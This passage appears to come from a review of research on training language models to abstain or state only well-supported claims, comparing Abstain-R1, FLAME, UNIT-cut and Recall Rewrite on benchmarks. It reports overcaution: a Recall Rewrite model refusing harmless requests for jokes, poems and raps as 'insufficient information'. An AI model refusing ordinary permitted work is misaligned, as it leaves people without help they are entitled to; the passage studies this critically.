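The gain on unanswerable questions shrank from 59 points on familiar sources to about 10 on new ones. On Abstain-QA, the trained model still answered 60% of the questions it should have declined. The SelfAware result is hard to interpret without the rate of needless refusals, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. The 3-billion-parameter model declined more unanswerable questions on all three tests than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model that declined 52%, 9% and 64% of them, but DeepSeek-R1 did much better on the answerable questions.

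Liang and colleagues say that Abstain-R1 preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the original model. But learning to abstain did lower accuracy on these questions. A version trained without any unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right on Abstain-Test, 10 points more than Abstain-R1, and declined only 0.5% of them.

Prompting also produced much of the gain on familiar sources. Given five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable, the original model declined 59% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test. A 32-billion-parameter model with the same kind of prompt declined 66%, nearly as many as Abstain-R1, and made fewer needless refusals.

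### Why claim-level uncertainty misleads in reasoning

UNIT-cut and UNIT-ref have a different problem outside factual questions. They rely on claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which scores each claim given the text before it and so can miss an error that follows from an earlier one.

In a two-step calculation from Wu and colleagues, an answer wrongly states that a = 3 and then derives b = 4 from that value. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 20% to "a = 3" and then 95% to "b = 4". CCP would put the uncertainty of the second claim at only about 5%, even though the claim is false and depends on a step to which the model assigned a low probability.

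UNIT-cut would then delete the first step and keep the conclusion, which would teach the model to state results without their reasons. UNIT-ref would flag the first step but not the conclusion, so a reader who checked only the flagged step might still trust the final answer. A better measure would have to apply the uncertainty about a step to every step that depends on it.

Creative writing causes another problem. One LIMA answer describes an ordinary morning as a struggle with a screaming "monster", who turns out to be a toddler. The base model would probably assign low probability to many of those words, but they are not factual errors. CCP also can't check facts in tables, such as a list of German cities and their populations in another LIMA answer.

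More than 20% of LIMA is creative writing, and roughly another 25% is reasoning, maths or coding. UNIT-cut and UNIT-ref leave these examples unchanged, so any gain in truthfulness on these tasks would have to carry over from the factual examples.

### Coding, maths and following instructions

Becker and colleagues used three benchmarks to check whether training on the edited answers damaged other abilities. HumanEval+ tests coding and counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works. GSM8K tests school maths, and IFEval tests whether a reply follows instructions about its form, such as putting the title in double angle brackets.

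| Training answers | HumanEval+ | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 83.8% | 83.6% | 57.5% |
| FLAME | 87.8% | 81.3% | 54.3% |
| UNIT-cut | 83.0% | 81.6% | 56.6% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 85.6% | 82.6% | 52.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.3% | 81.3% | 54.3% |

Coding performance did not suffer, even though nearly a third of the refusals in Recall Rewrite's training data involved code. Maths scores fell by 1 to 2.3 points. Becker and colleagues attribute Recall Rewrite's drop to chance variation between training runs, because the model never refused a problem and its mistakes were ordinary slips, such as working out the tip on a $15 pizza but forgetting to add the price. But every edited dataset lowered the score, so the editing may also have slightly reduced maths ability.

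Recall Rewrite's IFEval score dropped because the model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems, riddles and raps. When asked for a short joke about a man who works at the IRS, it replied that it had "insufficient information". The ordinary model passed two-thirds of those 30 prompts, compared with 13% for the Recall Rewrite model. On the 504 prompts where Recall Rewrite's reply contained no refusal, the two models scored almost the same.

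The refusals probably came from mistakes in the training data. The rewriting step had turned the answers to "Tell me a funny joke!" and to a request for a drawing of a cat into refusals, and the model seems to have generalised from them. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding refusals when the filter has removed no claims, which would prevent some of these mistakes.

A false answer can also pass IFEval. The Recall Rewrite model refused to write an essay on the 2000 US presidential election and failed that prompt. The ordinary model passed because it put the essay's title in the required brackets, although the essay wrongly called George W. Bush the incumbent president.

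### Larger models, other languages and longer conversations

Most of these training experiments use models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, English text and one question at a time. However, Lin and colleagues applied FLAME to a 70-billion-parameter model, and Dentan and colleagues tested CCP in four languages, though they did not train models with it. Liang and colleagues cite KnowGuard, a 2025 study of when a model should abstain over several rounds of a medical consultation.

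Larger models can recall more facts, so a filter such as Recall Rewrite should remove fewer claims from their training answers. That could reduce both the gain in truthfulness and the loss of helpfulness. In other languages, the filter could remove more claims and increase both effects, because a base model may recall a fact in English but not in a language that was less common in its training data. The filter would then have to test the model separately in each language.

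The problem with the two-step sum could recur in longer conversations. If a model's first reply wrongly describes Maja Jager as a Swedish singer, that claim becomes part of the input for its second reply. If the user then asks about her albums, the answer may look certain by CCP because it fits the earlier mistake.
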